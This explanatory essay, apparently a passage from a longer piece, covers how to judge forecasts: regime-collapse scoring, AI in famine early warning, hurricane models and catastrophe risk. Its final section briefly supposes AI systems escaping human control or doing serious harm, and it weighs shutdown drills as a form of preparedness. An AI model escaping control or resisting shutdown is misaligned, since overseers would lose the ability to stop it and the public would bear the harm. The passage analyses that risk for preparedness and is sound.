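Lower scores are better, so RAND's 20 percent forecast scores worse than the 5 percent forecast if the regime survives and worse than the 60 percent forecast if it collapses. This would happen even if 20 percent were the true probability.

Survival would also be very weak evidence against RAND. It has a 95 percent chance if the true risk is 5 percent and an 80 percent chance if the true risk is 20 percent, so someone who had thought these two risks equally plausible should then favour the lower one by only 54 to 46. A collapse would be stronger evidence. It would favour a 20 percent risk over a 5 percent risk by four to one, but it would also favour a 60 percent risk over a 20 percent risk by three to one.

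RAND's other forecasts would provide much more evidence of the system's accuracy. If it has given 50 independent events a chance of about 20 percent each, around ten should have happened. If the true chances were only 5 percent, two or three would have happened. An agency should therefore ask for the complete list of forecasts, with the rule for judging each outcome. For Iran, the agency would need to know whether a military takeover that kept most officials in place counts as a collapse.

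A user can also check whether the forecast changes sensibly over time. A 20 percent risk spread evenly over a year should fall to about 11 percent after six months without a catastrophe, and to about 2 percent when one month is left. Only new signs of danger would justify a forecast that was still 20 percent at that point.

### Where AI can help with famine warnings

Anderson, Becker-Reshef and colleagues (2026) favour using AI where data are plentiful, as in satellite mapping and forecasts of climate and crops. Their *Nature Food* commentary, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning for food security*, is much more cautious about using it to predict hunger directly, because there are few past cases to learn from, new kinds of shock keep appearing, and the parties to a war may falsify data.

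The University of Maryland, where Anderson works, describes one of their examples. In East Africa in 2022, some households had reached the most severe level of hunger, but the representative survey data did not show how bad things were. Analysts knew the weaknesses of the hunger scale in use. They also looked at household debts, livestock sales and the animals' condition, and recognised the emergency early.

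*AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises* (Button, 2026) describes a FEWS NET experiment that trained models to track herds in East Africa using satellite images. The satellites took pictures around midday, when cattle shelter from the sun under trees, so the images showed no cattle. A user who didn't know this might have concluded that the herds had died or moved away.

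These examples show the need to understand how the data came about, but they don't show that only a person can do so. A language model may well be able to account for cattle seeking shade at noon, and it could have used information about the debts and livestock sales if someone had recorded it. Researchers could test this by giving a model and FEWS NET's analysts the same evidence, sealing both sets of projections and scoring them against later household surveys.

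FEWS NET has an interest in the answer, and two of the commentary's 15 authors work there. But the others include Machefer and Vesco, who have worked on machine-learning forecasts of hunger and conflict, so the advice doesn't come only from analysts with jobs to protect.

The commentary also suggests a less risky use. A language model could search decades of FEWS NET reports for situations that resemble a new crisis. Analysts could then read the old reports and judge the resemblance for themselves.

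### Where surveys have stopped

The case for relying more on AI is strongest where analysts have little new evidence either. Devex's *As famine data dries up, can AI step in?* described the growing interest in AI in 2025, when there was no obvious replacement for the funding that FEWS NET had lost. FEWS NET has since returned, but many surveys have not, and in those places an agency without a fresh assessment has to choose between a model and an old map.

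A model could easily be the better choice. Some of Machefer and colleagues' models worked reasonably well without the last known IPC phase, and satellites and news reports cover places that survey teams can't reach. Another model, already in use in Somalia and Yemen, captures past crises with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Food Tank's *Seeing the Signs* (2025). That figure would be more informative alongside the accuracy of a no-change forecast, which was 76 percent in the FEWS NET evaluation.

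Nobody may notice when such a model goes wrong, because the missing surveys are also needed to check it. The commentary warns that aid organisations may use AI mainly to save money. If a government stops paying for surveys because a model seems to work, it also stops collecting the data that could show that it doesn't.

A small number of surveys would reduce this risk. Suppose a model covers 300 districts and an agency can afford to survey 30, chosen at random. If the model puts 12 of the 30 in crisis and the surveys find 18, the model is probably missing many crises in the other 270 as well. The agency should not survey only the districts the model rates as worst, because it would never find the crises the model missed.

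### How hurricane models earned trust

Little research seems to exist on how officials weigh a machine's forecast against an analyst's. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argues that a single probability is hard to use because decision-makers also need to know why something is likely and what would change it. He works with an AI forecasting company and thinks AI can supply these explanations cheaply. An experiment could test how much the source matters by giving officials the same warning and explanation, telling half of them that an analyst wrote it and the other half that an AI model did, and comparing their decisions.

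Button's article quotes Becker-Reshef as saying that a new model can't have trusted relationships with governments from the start, and adds that trust takes decades to build. Hurricane forecasting suggests that trust can develop much faster. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025. By November 2026, the center ranked Google DeepMind's model among its best tools, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. On average, the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

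Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared the model with the center's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30 percent five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well.

Forecasters could learn this quickly because hurricane forecasts are easy to score. The center issues one every six hours, or 28 for a storm that lasts a week, and within five days of each forecast, everyone knows where the storm went. The 28 forecasts are not independent, but a season has many storms. Evacuating a city also doesn't change the storm's path, whereas food aid can prevent the famine that a model predicted.

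Famine forecasters can copy part of this. A model that forecasts next month's maize price in 100 markets every month produces 1,200 forecasts a year that can be scored. Bad scores would be a reason to distrust any famine forecast that depended on its prices, though good scores wouldn't prove that it can predict famine.

### When the event has never happened

Famines and wars are rare, but a forecast of one can be compared with past cases. Some people warn that AI systems could themselves cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a weapon or by escaping human control. There is no record of an AI system killing a million people, so nobody can calculate a base rate, precision or recall for warnings of such an event.

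The no-change forecast doesn't help much either. It has been right every year so far, but such a forecast is always right until the first disaster happens. If the risk were 5 percent a year, there would be a 60 percent chance of ten years without a catastrophe. A quiet decade is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low, and weaker still if AI systems become more capable during it.

A forecaster can instead break the event into steps. Suppose a language model estimates the chance of such a catastrophe within ten years like this, with each probability assuming that the earlier steps have happened:

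1. AI systems become capable of causing it: 50 percent.
2. Someone uses such a system without adequate safeguards: 40 percent.
3. The system begins to do serious harm: 20 percent.
4. Nobody stops it in time: 50 percent.

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 2 percent. If every step is half as likely, the result is about 0.1 percent, and if every step is one and a half times as likely, it is 10 percent. Modest disagreements about the steps can therefore make the highest estimate about 80 times the lowest. The list may also leave out another route to catastrophe, but people can use it to see where they disagree, which they can't do with the 2 percent alone.

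Researchers can test AI models on tasks that resemble some steps in a catastrophe forecast. In the Delphi method, a panel of experts makes estimates and revises them after seeing the others' views. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses language models as the panel. In its accuracy test, the models estimated how often an AI agent would succeed at hacking tasks, given the results of other agents. Most models had average calibration errors of only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. But the ranges that panel members considered plausible missed the true value in 20 to 61 percent of cases.

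This is useful evidence about the first step, since hacking ability is one way an AI system could become dangerous. It is much less useful for judging the third and fourth steps, because the models had results from many similar agents to compare, and there is no such set of results for catastrophes.

Near-term indicators can test part of a longer-term forecast if two forecasters choose them in advance and assign them different probabilities. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe by 2040 at 20 percent and another puts it at 1 percent. The first gives a 90 percent chance that an AI system will get past a specified set of security controls in a test by the end of 2028, and the second gives 30 percent. If this happens, it favours the first forecaster's view of AI progress by three to one. If it doesn't, that favours the second's view by seven to one.

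But the first forecaster could be right about what AI systems will be able to do and wrong about what will follow. Correct forecasts of progress should raise confidence in the early steps of the argument, but not in the later ones. A good record on ForecastBench has the same limit, because it comes mostly from questions that resolve within months.

Preparedness is easier to check, and the lessons from famine apply almost unchanged. A government can find out who has the legal power to order a dangerous system shut down, whether that person can reach the company at night, and how long a shutdown takes in a drill. Regardless of how likely a catastrophe is, a plan that allows three hours for a shutdown has failed if the drill takes three days.

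| Part of the warning | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Events expected within a year or two | Fix the date and scoring rule now, then score them |
| The forecaster's general skill | Score hundreds of ordinary forecasts |
| Who can act, and how fast | Check the law and run a timed drill |
| How much harm the plan would prevent | Only partly, through exercises and smaller incidents |
| The probability of the catastrophe itself | No direct check |

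The cost rule can still help when nobody knows the probability. Suppose estimates range from 0.1 to 10 percent and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A $1 million drill that would prevent 0.1 percent of that loss is worth its cost if the probability is above 0.1 percent, which covers almost the whole range. A $10 billion programme that would prevent a tenth of the loss is worth its cost only above 10 percent, so the government would have to believe the highest estimate.

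The rule becomes dangerous when the imagined loss is large enough to justify any expense. If the loss were $1,000 trillion, the same $10 billion programme would be worth its cost at a probability of 0.01 percent, and nobody could tell from any record whether the true probability was higher or lower. Anyone who proposes such spending should have to show that the programme would work and that the same money wouldn't prevent more harm elsewhere.
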